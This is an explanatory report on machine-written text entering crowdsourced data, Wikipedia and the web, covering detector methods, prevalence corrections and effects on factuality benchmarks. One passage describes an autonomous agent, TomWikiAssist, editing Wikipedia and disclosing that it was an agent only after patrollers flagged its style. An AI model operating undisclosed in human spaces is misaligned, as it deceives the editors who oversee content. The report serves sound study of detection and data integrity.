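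False accusations are a serious risk when misconduct is rare. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's own checker caught all 125 surveys that AI programs had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. With a sample that small, its false alarm rate could still be about 2%. At that rate, if only 1% of surveys came from programs, most of the respondents it flagged would be innocent.

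There is little evidence that better pay reduces model use, though it is a popular suggestion. The 2023 Mechanical Turk study paid about $15 an hour and still found heavy use. Xu and Malkin paid the same rate on both platforms and got very different results. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, better-paid studies had slightly more AI assistance, even after adjusting for study length, perhaps because the work was harder.

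Choosing workers carefully looks more promising. Excluding the 21 heaviest users would have cut the rate of assisted submissions in that study from 1.0% to 0.4%, although a platform would have to identify such people in advance. Identity checks alone are less useful. In Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), Westwood calls for technology that verifies real human participation, but a verified person can still consult a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) found that keeping only respondents who matched a voter register did not reduce error in a 2024 survey. Supervised rooms and small in-house teams give buyers the most control, but they provide fewer and less varied annotators.

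### The case for declared use

Many researchers think that buyers should accept some model use and ask workers to declare it. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 61 of the 120 people who answered the question named situations in which it is partly acceptable, most often polishing the language of an answer. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues warned against equating model use with cheating and asked whether text written with a spellchecker should count as synthetic. Models can help people contribute to tasks in languages they do not write fluently. Strict bans may also make workers less willing to admit using a model.

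This argument is good when applied to surveys and many kinds of training data, but weaker for an answer key, because a label taken from a chatbot contains the chatbot's mistakes whether or not the worker declares it. A declaration at least lets the dataset's builders exclude those labels or analyse them separately.

Self-reports of AI use depend on workers telling the truth, and so far many do not admit it. Xu and Malkin promised their 150 Prolific participants that admitting to AI use would not affect payment, yet none admitted it, including those whose pasting had revealed it. In the 2023 Prolific study, only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of model use admitted it.

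Fourteen respondents in Velutharambath and colleagues' study rejected model use in crowd work altogether. Several argued that if a model's output is good enough, there is no reason to hire a crowd. A buyer could get the same label directly from the model, probably for less money.

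## How machine-written text enters Wikipedia

Wikipedia is probably the best-known reference corpus, and anyone can edit it, usually under a pseudonym and without proving any expertise. Readers are therefore supposed to trust the sources rather than the authors. Under its verifiability policy, editors must be able to attribute every claim to a reliable published source, and must cite one for any claim that someone is likely to challenge. They may not add conclusions that no published source draws. Volunteers called patrollers review each new article, and anyone who doubts a sentence can look up its source.

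Editors cannot look up every source, so they also judge a text by how it reads. Sage Ross is the chief technology officer of Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings students and other newcomers to Wikipedia. He explained in the nonprofit's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that editors used to trust a newcomer more if the writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. A chatbot can now give any text those qualities.

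### New articles and rewritten passages

Some machine-written articles come from newcomers who paste in a chatbot's answer and see nothing wrong with it. Others come from people promoting a person, product or cause, who can now use a chatbot to imitate Wikipedia's neutral tone, which used to take them hard work.

AI agents can now write Wikipedia articles without a human author. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an account of that name that began editing in the first week of March 2026 and created several articles about AI safety and forecasting. Its article on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future, was a competent summary. Patrollers flagged it on March 6, but only because they recognised the style, and the account then disclosed that it was an autonomous agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*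 (Adair, 2026), Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer editor in France, says that an agent can work around the clock and do far more damage than a person using a chatbot.

Rewritten passages are harder to notice because people wrote the rest of the article. An editor may ask a model only to improve the wording, but the new sentence may say something the cited source does not support. Many newcomers don't think of this as using AI. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, participants whose text a detector had flagged often said they had "just" used the writing assistant Grammarly to copyedit. In the organisation's experience, Grammarly's smallest corrections never set off the detector, but its more advanced features do.

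Machine-written text can also spread within Wikipedia. In a handful of cases, the flagged text was a section that a participant had copied from an existing article as a starting point. Someone outside the programme had added it to that article with a chatbot's help.

### Paid translators

Language models can add errors to Wikipedia even when they translate a finished article with sources, which seems like their safest use. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with these models. One OKA job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, listed an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week, and mentioned over 1,500 articles already published.

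Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and new sentences with no source. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, French nobles, cited a page of a book for the family's origin, but that page does not mention the family. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had new paragraphs that cited unrelated sources. Lebleu took the first translations on the list to avoid picking bad cases, but a few articles are too small a sample to estimate an error rate.

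Editors decided to block individual translators rather than ban OKA. A translator who receives four justified warnings within six months for claims that fail verification will be blocked after the next one, and other editors may then delete that person's work without checking each article. OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, acknowledged errors but told 404 Media that translators are paid by the hour, have no fixed quota and must check their text against the cited sources. OKA has since asked them to run each draft through a second model that looks for differences from the original. That may work better than asking a second model whether a claim is true, because the model has both texts to compare. The comparison would not catch mistakes already in the original article, and Zimmermann presents it as an addition to human review.

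### AI-generated news sites as sources

An editor can write every word of an article and still pass on machine-written claims by citing a website that a model wrote. The largest count of such citations comes from France, where the technology news site Next has been compiling a list of French-language news sites it considers largely AI-generated. On November 12, 2026, Next reported that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references and footnotes to 2,187 of the roughly 20,000 sites on its list, or about 14 per cited site. Wikipedia therefore cites more than 10% of the sites on the list, though links to them would make up a far smaller share of all its references. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), a digest from a French research information institute, reproduces Next's count.

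The list seems fairly reliable. Next identifies the sites by eye, and in 2025 it gave Wikipedia's volunteers an earlier list of just over 800 sites cited in the encyclopedia. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), an article written jointly by Next and Wikimédia France, reports that the volunteers found no false positives. But the current list is much longer, and because it classifies whole sites, some of the 30,000 references may lead to pages that a person wrote. Some of the machine-written pages may also be accurate, but the main concern is that probably nobody checked them before publication.

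Next had detected only 1,000 of these sites in January 2025. Part of the growth since then must come from more thorough searching, because users of Next's browser extension have sent in over 5,000 reports. According to audience measurements cited by Truong, the share of the French population visiting the 250 most popular sites also rose, from 25% in October 2025 to almost 40% in April 2026. Because these sites imitate the look and language of the press, a volunteer searching for a source can easily mistake one for a newspaper.

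Chatbots may make such citations more likely. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian who has his students write for Wikipedia, said at Wiki Education's event that chatbots favour freely available web pages over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship. Some real newspapers are also becoming harder to check. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reports that The New York Times and The Guardian have limited the Internet Archive's access to their articles, largely because they worry that AI companies would collect them there. Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million news articles in that archive.

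Wikimédia France and Next plan to remove existing references to the AI-generated sites and block new ones. In December 2026, volunteers are working through 31 of the 2,187 sites. This could still remove many references if they chose the most cited sites.

### Real sources that do not support the sentence

Wiki Education has provided the most detailed evidence about what goes wrong in machine-written articles. Its staff used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, to check all 3,078 new articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, about 6%, and none from before ChatGPT launched. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

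Only 7% of the flagged articles, about 12, contained invented sources, fewer than expected. More than two-thirds failed verification because plausible sentences cited real, seemingly relevant sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

Wikipedia's information page on large language models gives an example of a model adding plausible details to a false claim. Someone told Google's Gemini that greater-toothed pademelons can be seen in wildlife preserves in Queensland. Pademelons are small relatives of the kangaroo, but there is no greater-toothed species. Gemini agreed and added that the animals are shy and nocturnal, apparently using details from an Australian Museum article about a real pademelon. A citation to that article would look convincing to anyone who did not open it.

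A claim may be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. Ross said in September 2026 that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail at linking a particular claim to a particular source. When that happens, the citation adds no evidence, and the claim rests only on the model's output. Someone who uses the article to check another model's answer is then comparing one model's output with another's, even though the article cites a source.

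The review covered only flagged articles, so it does not show how often articles by human newcomers fail the same test, though some certainly do. Participants in Wiki Education's programmes wrote the articles using the chatbots available up to mid-2025. Newer models may do better, although Wunsch said in September 2026 that he had found a failure in every flagged text he had checked.

In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began running participants' edits through Pangram almost as soon as they were made and emailing anyone whose text it flagged. Of 1,406 alerts, only 314 concerned live articles, and most of the rest came from drafts and early exercises. Based on the earlier trend, staff had expected about 25% of participants to add machine-written text to articles, but Pangram flagged article text from only 5%. *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), the organisation's follow-up, reports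 that the flagged share of students' contributions had fallen from a peak in spring 2025 to just above 10%. This figure is a share of contributions, so it can't be compared with the 5%, which is a share of participants.

Training and quick feedback probably caused much of the decline, but some of it could come from students who learned to disguise machine-written text. Wiki Education says it has no good way to estimate how much Pangram misses.

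### Clean-up and the new rules

In 2023, Lebleu and other volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup after noticing articles whose style did not match the rest of Wikipedia, as Lebleu recounts in WUSF's *Wikipedia editors publish new guide to help readers detect entries* (2025). By February 2026, the project had over 200 registered members.

A chatbot can write an article in seconds, but deleting one normally requires about a week of discussion. In August 2025, English Wikipedia therefore let administrators delete some machine-written pages immediately. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reasoning that editors must be able to remove bogus content as quickly as others can generate it. The rule covers only pages with clear signs that nobody reviewed them, such as nonexistent references or leftover phrases addressed to the chatbot's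 user. According to the information page, these criteria seldom apply, which is consistent with Wiki Education's finding that few machine-written articles contain invented sources.

Wikipedia's first general guideline on language models, dated November 24, 2025, advised against using them to write new articles from scratch but did not cover additions to existing ones (Willison, 2025). Earlier attempts at a broader rule had failed because editors could not agree on the details, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026). By early 2026, the editors who handle complaints were receiving more reports about language models than they could manage. On March 20, the community accepted a stricter version proposed by Lebleu, after a small group for Wikipedia, just over 40 editors, discussed it and overwhelmingly supported it.

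Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, editors may not use a model to generate or rewrite article content. There are two exceptions:

- **Copyediting:** editors may ask a model for suggestions on their own writing and adopt some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content. The original wording allowed "refinements". Editors soon narrowed this to "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), which covers such things as spelling, punctuation and overlong sentences.
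- **Translation:** editors may translate articles from another language's Wikipedia. Under Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation, they must know both languages well enough to confirm the translation and must check that the text reflects the original article's sources fairly.

Under the ban, according to the information page, an editor who is reasonably certain that a model wrote a passage can remove it without first finding a specific mistake. Anyone who wants to keep the passage has to show that it meets Wikipedia's standards. Wiki Education's experience explains the appeal of this approach, since its staff spent far more time cleaning up the 178 articles than their writers had probably spent creating them.

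German-language Wikipedia had adopted its own ban a month earlier, by 208 votes to 108, as reported in The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content while other language editions take a softer* (2026). The two sets of rules are similar for articles but differ elsewhere:

| | English Wikipedia | German Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion pages | Editors may hide obviously machine-written comments | The ban applies in full |
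| Machine-written sources | Unreliable unless a reputable publisher has checked them for accuracy | Banned if recognisably machine-written |
| Penalties | Require more evidence than writing style | Permanent blocks for repeat offenders, if the evidence is very clear |

Under both bans, editors may still use chatbots to find sources, spot gaps in an article or choose a topic. In a survey of seven classes, students described 87% of such uses as helpful, and none reported using AI to draft text, although people often don't admit to it. A model can therefore influence which subjects Wikipedia covers and which sources it cites, even when people write all the sentences.

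### False accusations and accurate text

The most common objection is that nobody can prove who wrote a text. Critics of the German ban warned of endless disputes over suspected violations. The advice page *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models identified machine-written articles about 90% of the time. Even they will wrongly accuse some people, especially where machine-written text is rare.

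An editor with 16 years' experience describes such a case in the forum thread *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*. Other editors accused this person of adding AI-generated text to an article that the editor had largely written, and formal complaints to two Wikipedia bodies led nowhere. The thread gives only this editor's account. The English guideline warns that some people naturally write like a language model and that penalties require more than stylistic evidence, but this protects editors from being blocked more than it protects their text from being deleted.

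Others object that the rules can remove accurate text because of its origin. Opponents in the German vote argued that the quality of the text should matter, not how someone produced it, according to heise online's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban*. They also wanted such a far-reaching change to require a two-thirds majority, which the final vote missed by three votes. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) raises the question of whether using chatbots to write articles should be legitimate, now that younger people use them routinely.

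Wiki Education uses a less drastic rule. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the author to quote the source passage that supports each claim. The text may return if the author can do this. The rule keeps accurate text without requiring anyone to prove who wrote it. It works because Wiki Education has paid staff and can contact its participants, whereas volunteers often deal with anonymous accounts that never reply.

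Opponents of the strict ban overlook that it helps people who use Wikipedia to test models. Machine-written text that a person has checked against its source may be accurate, but an article written entirely by people is also independent of the models being tested. The German rule on sources shows how difficult that independence is to maintain. Many reputable scientific journals now allow authors to use language models if they disclose it, and heise online expects disputes over whether Wikipedia can still cite them.

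### Circular citation

Wikipedia could end up citing its own errors long before chatbots existed. Someone adds a false claim, a journalist copies it, and an editor later cites the journalist's article as the source. Wikipedia's editors call this citogenesis, a term from a 2011 comic by Randall Munroe. In 2008, for example, an American student made up the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to the animal's Wikipedia article. Newspapers and books repeated the name, and the article eventually cited one of the newspapers.

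This used to require at least one writer who believed the claim and a publisher willing to print it, so it could take months or years. Models can make it much faster. Ross says chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, which has made even obscure articles a target for manipulation. An automated news site can then publish the claim, and an editor can cite that site. Editors often cite such sites. Next counted 30,000 references to them, but the count doesn't measure how many of the cited pages took their claims from Wikipedia. A news site isn't always needed, because models writing text for Wikipedia sometimes cite Wikipedia itself, according to the information page, which its rules do not allow.

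Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, could make such errors harder to spot. It began with roughly 800,000 machine-generated articles, according to The Decoder, and some of them follow Wikipedia's text almost word for word. If the same claim appears in both encyclopedias, one may have copied it from the other, so their agreement is weak evidence that the claim is true.

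## Measuring how much text is machine-written

A finished text doesn't reliably show how it was written, so researchers have to infer what share of the texts on Wikipedia, or on the websites it cites, comes from language models. The true share is called the prevalence. Some researchers run a detector such as Pangram on each text and count the ones it flags. Others estimate the share for a whole collection from changes in its vocabulary, without judging individual texts.

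### How detectors classify a text

Binoculars, an open-source detector, relies on the fact that language models tend to choose words that another language model would expect. A text's perplexity measures how unexpected its words are to a model. Human writing usually has higher perplexity than machine-written text, but so does any text on an odd subject, whoever wrote it. Binoculars allows for this by comparing the perplexity with the cross-perplexity, which measures how unexpected one model's predictions for the same passage are to a second model:

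score = log(perplexity) ÷ log(cross-perplexity)

Binoculars flags a text if its score falls below a chosen threshold. A lower threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more machine-written text. Text that the detector's two models saw in training can also score low, which is a problem for Wikipedia articles. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, point out that the models usually used with Binoculars were trained partly on Wikipedia.

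Pangram, the detector that Wiki Education uses, is a classifier trained on examples labelled as human- or machine-written, so its accuracy depends on how well those examples match the texts it later classifies. GPTZero, another commercial detector, reports the probability that a text is machine-written, but outsiders cannot inspect how it calculates that probability.

### Estimating a share from word frequencies

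Language models use some words, such as "crucial" and "additionally", more than people do, and others less. If a model has revised some of the texts in a collection, the frequencies of these words shift in proportion to the share revised.

Suppose a word used to appear 100 times per million words, and appears 300 times per million in text that a model has revised. Revising the whole collection would add 200 uses per million. If the word now appears 104 times, the excess is 4, which suggests that a model revised 2% of the text. A second word used to appear 500 times per million and appears half as often after revision, so the full effect is −250. If it now appears 490 times, the excess is −10, and the estimate is 4%. The usual way to combine such estimates is least squares:

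share = sum of (excess × full effect) ÷ sum of (full effect)²

Here that gives (800 + 2,500) ÷ (40,000 + 62,500), or 3.2%. The second word has more weight because revision changes its frequency by a larger amount.

Huang, Xu and colleagues applied this method to English Wikipedia in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025). To measure the full effect, they had GPT-4o-mini revise passages from the January 2022 versions of Featured Articles, which Wikipedia's editors consider its best. They took the expected frequencies from the 2018 to 2020 versions of the articles they were studying. Vocabulary also changes for other reasons, so they chose words that gave stable estimates before 2023 and subtracted the remaining trend.

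The method does not single out individual authors, and it can detect light revision spread over many articles. But the result depends on which model and instructions the researchers use to measure the full effect, and editors may use different ones. The method also cannot distinguish machine-written text from text by people who have picked up words that a model uses often.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

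The share of texts that a detector flags is not the prevalence, because some flags are wrong and some machine-written texts escape. Two rates describe these errors. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags, and the sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it correctly flags. The flagged share is then

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

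Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The table applies it to a collection in which a detector flags 6% of texts.

| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Estimated prevalence | Share of flagged texts that people wrote |
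|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 6.3% | 16% |
| 1% | 50% | 10.2% | 15% |
| 3% | 80% | 3.9% | 48% |

In the first row, the two kinds of error almost cancel out. Lower sensitivity raises the estimate by more than half. Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 3% lowers the estimate by more than a third, and almost half of the flagged texts are then human-written. When machine-written text is rare, small differences in the false positive rate change the estimate greatly. In this example, a false positive rate of 6% would reduce it to zero.

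### Estimates for Wikipedia

In an early estimate, Brooks and colleagues ran GPTZero and Binoculars on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They set the thresholds to flag about 1% of articles from before March 2022. GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.4%, and Binoculars flagged 96. They subtracted the 1% from GPTZero's rate and reported the remaining 4.4% as a lower bound. They did not divide by the detector's sensitivity, because measuring it would have required imitating all the ways editors use models.

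The overlap between the two detectors' results gives a rough idea of how many machine-written articles they missed. After subtracting about 27 false positives each, GPTZero flagged about 129 machine-written articles and Binoculars about 69, with 45 in common. If their misses were independent, GPTZero caught roughly two thirds of the machine-written articles (45 of 69) and Binoculars one third (45 of 129). That would put the total at just under 200 articles, or 7%. If some machine-written articles tend to escape both detectors, the true number is higher.

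*The Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, published a critical review of the study, *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles*. In it, Bayer points out that different software extracted the text of the old and new articles, and detectors can react to small differences in formatting. Articles that people have edited for years may also differ from new ones in other ways. Brooks and colleagues had considered this and found that heavily edited old articles scored slightly higher for machine writing, so the actual false positive rate for new articles might be below 1%. Bayer replies that the same finding could be a reason to doubt the detectors. If the false positive rate for new articles were 3%, GPTZero's lower bound would fall from 4.4% to 2.4%.

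Bayer also objects that the study does not show how much machine-written text reached readers. Most of the 45 articles that both detectors flagged already carried a warning from editors or bots, and moderators had deleted some of them. The flagged articles had fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles in general (0.67 versus 0.97), which probably made them easier for patrollers to notice.

An October 2026 IEEE Spectrum interview with Lebleu, the co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, gave much higher estimates, made with Pangram, of the machine-written share of new articles and drafts: about 20% in late 2025 and 15–16% in early 2026. Wikipedia's stricter rules may have caused the decline, but Pangram could also be missing more text from newer models or from editors who disguise it.

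| Estimate | Texts covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and colleagues | New articles, August 2024 | Two detectors | At least 4.4% |
| Wiki Education | Participants' new articles, 2022 to mid-2025 | Pangram | 6% flagged |
| Huang and colleagues | All articles in selected categories, January 2025 | Word frequencies | About 1% in some categories |
| IEEE Spectrum | New articles and drafts, late 2025 | Pangram | About 20% |
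| IEEE Spectrum | New articles and drafts, early 2026 | Pangram | 15–16% |

These estimates differ mainly because they cover different texts. Huang and colleagues looked at all the articles in broad categories such as chemistry and philosophy, and people wrote most of that text before ChatGPT existed. If an encyclopedia grows by 3% a year and a fifth of its new articles are machine-written, the machine-written share of the whole rises by only about 0.6 percentage points a year. An estimate of 1% for all articles is therefore compatible with a much higher one for new articles.

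Drafts probably explain part of the gap between 2024 and 2025. Many drafts never become articles, and those that reviewers reject may well be machine-written more often than the rest. Models also became more popular that year. The detectors also measure different things. Brooks and colleagues used GPTZero's probability that a model had written the entire text, which can miss an article that a person and a model wrote together. None of these figures gives the share of machine-written text in the articles people read today.

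### A quarter of web pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, made the most careful estimate for the web as a whole. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the public web taken by Common Crawl, a web archive, between January 2019 and August 2026. By August 2026, about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of text contained machine-written or machine-edited text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

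The share varied widely between kinds of page:

| Pages in August 2026 | Machine-written or machine-edited |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |

A site is central if many other well-connected sites link to it. The top group has about 900 sites, including Wikimedia, the Internet Archive, Harvard and the European Union, but also platforms such as Wix and WordPress.org. Its 11.6% figure is therefore not an estimate for authoritative sources. The figures for government and university addresses are more useful for that, though still imperfect.

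Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the correction above. They ran an open version of Pangram on every page and Binoculars on those with English text. They estimated the false positive rate using 30 snapshots from before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models, and let it vary with the page's language, length, type of address and centrality. They estimated the sensitivity from texts of known origin, then weighted the results to match the mix of pages in each snapshot.

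Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of pre-2022 pages written only in English and 28.5% of those written in English and another language. The false alarms often came from the same sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them rather than the writing. As a check, the researchers ran the newer commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. This is strong evidence that Open Pangram's flags on the old pages were mistakes.

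High false positive rates make some estimates fragile. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 20.2% of the bilingual pages from August 2026 contain machine-written text. If Open Pangram still flags 28.5% of the human-written pages and detects about 72% of the others, about three in five of its flags on these pages are false. The 72% is its detection rate on English benchmarks outside its training data. With that many false flags, a moderate error in either rate would change the estimate considerably.

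The model assumes that its two detectors make independent errors, as Hui and Walter assumed for tuberculosis tests. The assumption held well for human-written pages, where both detectors flagged 5,278 pages compared with 5,422 expected by chance. On machine-written text, the detectors' misses correlated at up to 0.27, which makes the prevalence estimate somewhat too low. The result depends mostly on Open Pangram, because the fitted model implies that Binoculars did hardly better than chance on web pages.

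The reported range of 22.9% to 24.4% reflects uncertainty about the detectors' error rates only to the extent that the model accounts for it. The researchers allowed the sensitivity to change once after 2021 and then held it constant. The estimated growth since 2025 would therefore be too high if text from later language models was easier to detect, and too low if it was harder.

### New pages and existing pages

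Other studies of the web give estimates ranging from a tenth to a half. kaztaira (2026), in *「35％がAI製」ネット新規ページで米調査*, reports that Pew Research Center ran the detector Open Pangram on English pages from Common Crawl. It flagged 9.6% of a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026 as AI-generated, and 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's launch.

According to Visokay and colleagues, the marketing firm Graphite found that nearly half of the new English-language articles in its sample were mainly machine-written, a share that stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. This is compatible with Pew's figure of 35%, because Graphite counted only articles, while Pew's figure covers all kinds of pages from almost four years, including 2023, when far fewer people used language models to write.

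Machine-written text can be growing faster across all web pages even though its share of new articles has levelled off. With that share now near half, each month's new articles add more machine-written text to the web than they did while the share was still rising.

Pew's figure for all English pages, 9.6%, is less than a third of the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues found for English-only pages. Separating new pages from existing ones does not explain this gap. Pew did not correct its figure for detector error, but such error is unlikely to account for the whole difference. Even with no false positives, Open Pangram would have to miss about 70% of machine-written pages for the true share to be 32.8%.

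Pew's figures make the two estimates harder to reconcile. If nearly all the flagged pages were published after ChatGPT's launch, pages from that period made up about 27% of the sample (9.6 ÷ 35). Even if models had written all of them, the total would be below 32.8%. The two studies may have used different thresholds or different kinds of pages. Publication dates could also explain the difference, because many pages show no date and site owners can rewrite old pages. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, the share for English pages remains quite uncertain. Both studies found far more machine-written text on .com addresses than on .edu or .gov ones.

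### Newspapers, medical journals and press releases

Wikipedia's editors prefer newspapers and scholarly journals to ordinary web pages as sources. Russell and colleagues audited 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. According to Visokay and colleagues, the audit found machine-written text in about 9% of the articles, mostly at small local papers. A Wikipedia article about a small town is more likely to rely on such a paper than one about national politics.

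The best-known estimate for medicine uses word frequencies. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak and colleagues studied over 15 million biomedical abstracts and concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those from 2024. Many researchers probably used a model to improve the English in abstracts about their own research. In those cases the findings are still theirs, although the model may have changed the meaning of a sentence.

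Brooks and colleagues ran GPTZero on 8,326 press releases from United Nations country teams. The share it rated at least 50% likely to be machine-written rose from 1.6% in 2022 to 12.5% in 2023 and about 20% in 2024. Some of the flagged releases may be machine translations of text that people wrote in another language.

These percentages show how much text language models have influenced, not how many mistakes they added, so they give evaluators only indirect evidence of a problem. Detectors respond to style, but the errors that a reference shares with a language model are factual. A detector can therefore miss a chatbot's false claim that a person has reworded, or flag an accurate paragraph that a chatbot has polished.

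### Accuracy on realistic Wikipedia edits

Tests of detectors often use whole articles that a model wrote from a one-line request, but editors more often ask for help with a particular passage. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on text from three such tasks: writing or continuing a paragraph, summarising an article for its opening section, and making biased wording neutral. Six models produced 152,910 texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. For the paragraph task, the models received relevant source material as well as the topic, which made their writing more like the original human text.

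Four ready-made detectors, including Binoculars, classified over 93% of the generic articles correctly. On the realistic tasks in English, their accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%. Half the texts were human-written, so guessing would give 50%.

Such a drop could more than double a prevalence estimate. When a test set has equal numbers of human and machine-written texts, accuracy is the average of the sensitivity and the share of human texts correctly identified. A detector with a 1% false positive rate has a sensitivity of 47% at 73% accuracy and 21% at 60% accuracy. If it flagged 6% of a collection, the prevalence estimate corrected for these error rates would be 11% in the first case and 25% in the second.

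Classifiers detect machine-written text better when they are trained on realistic examples. Those that Quaremba and colleagues trained for each task were right 80% to 92% of the time on paragraphs and summaries, but only about 65% of the time on single sentences rewritten in a neutral tone. A classifier trained on generic articles did not transfer well to the realistic tasks, partly because it relied on superficial signs such as the symbols that mark section headings. The ready-made detectors in the test did not include Pangram or GPTZero, and the text came from GPT-4o and other models of that period, so the results do not establish the sensitivity of the detectors used for the newer Wikipedia estimates.

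English Wikipedia's rules allow for these weaknesses. 林 (2026) reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that even a very high detector score is not enough to justify deleting an article immediately.

### Ground truth for the detectors

Measuring a detector's error rates requires ground truth, in the form of texts whose origin is already known. Text from before 2022 is the best source for the false positive rate, because nearly all of it is human-written. When Wiki Education ran years of student work through Pangram, the lack of flags before ChatGPT's launch was therefore persuasive evidence of a low false positive rate. But topics, web design and people's writing habits change, so a detector that rarely flags an article from 2019 could still flag more of what people write now.

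Nobody can collect recent human writing with the same certainty about its origin. A benchmark's builders may label an essay as human because its author said so, and some authors will have used a model without admitting it. Suppose a detector's true false positive rate is 1% and its sensitivity is 80%, but 2% of the supposedly human texts in the benchmark are machine-written. The detector correctly flags most of those, but the benchmark counts them as errors, so the false positive rate appears to be about 2.6%. If the detector flags 6% of a collection, the estimated share of machine-written text then falls from 6.3% to 4.4%. If instead 2% of the supposedly machine-written texts were human, the estimate would rise only to 6.5%.

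Sensitivity has a different problem because it depends on the texts used to measure it. In the benchmarks that Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of English machine-written text. They left out results from one benchmark because Open Pangram's developers had trained it on similar texts from the same collection. Including those results would have raised the detector's apparent sensitivity from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the prevalence estimate by about a fifth. The only benchmark for other languages had text from 2023-era models, and Open Pangram caught just 36% of it. Pangram 4 caught 71% of the same texts, so wrong labels in the benchmark cannot explain most of Open Pangram's misses.

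Many of the recent estimates also depend on one company's detector, Pangram. Wiki Education, Pew, Visokay and colleagues and the newspaper audit all used versions of it, and the company's chief executive co-authored the audit. Pangram seems to be among the best detectors available, but agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than agreement between studies that used different detectors. If Pangram tends to miss text from a new language model, all of their estimates will be too low.

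Researchers can get more reliable labels by recording people as they write. The AITDNA collection has 353 English essays and scientific texts by recruited authors, who wrote 258 of them with a current language model. It records how much of each text the model produced. Open Pangram flagged 94% of the jointly written texts, compared with 34% for Binoculars. The typical jointly written text was about three quarters machine-written, so these results are weak evidence of how well either detector would catch an article in which a model wrote only a sentence or two.

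## Factuality tests that rely on partly machine-written references

A factuality test measures what share of the claims in a model's answers are true. The questions are open-ended, such as a request for someone's biography, so there is no fixed answer key, and a grader checks each claim against a reference corpus. If a language model wrote part of that corpus, the grader may find a page that repeats the tested model's mistake and mark the false claim as correct.

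### From an answer to a score

Most current tests follow the pattern of *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which asks models for biographies of people who have a Wikipedia page. The automated version scores each biography in three steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims that each contain one piece of information.
2. A search program finds the five most relevant passages in the person's Wikipedia article.
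3. A grading model reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim.

The score is the share of a biography's claims that are supported, averaged over the biographies the model writes, excluding refusals. For example, one sentence listing television programmes in which the performer Ylona Garcia had appeared contained eight claims. Human checkers found support for four, found none for two of the appearances, and judged two claims about those programmes irrelevant, so the sentence scores 50%.

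Human checkers gave ChatGPT an overall score of 58% in 2023. Its score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

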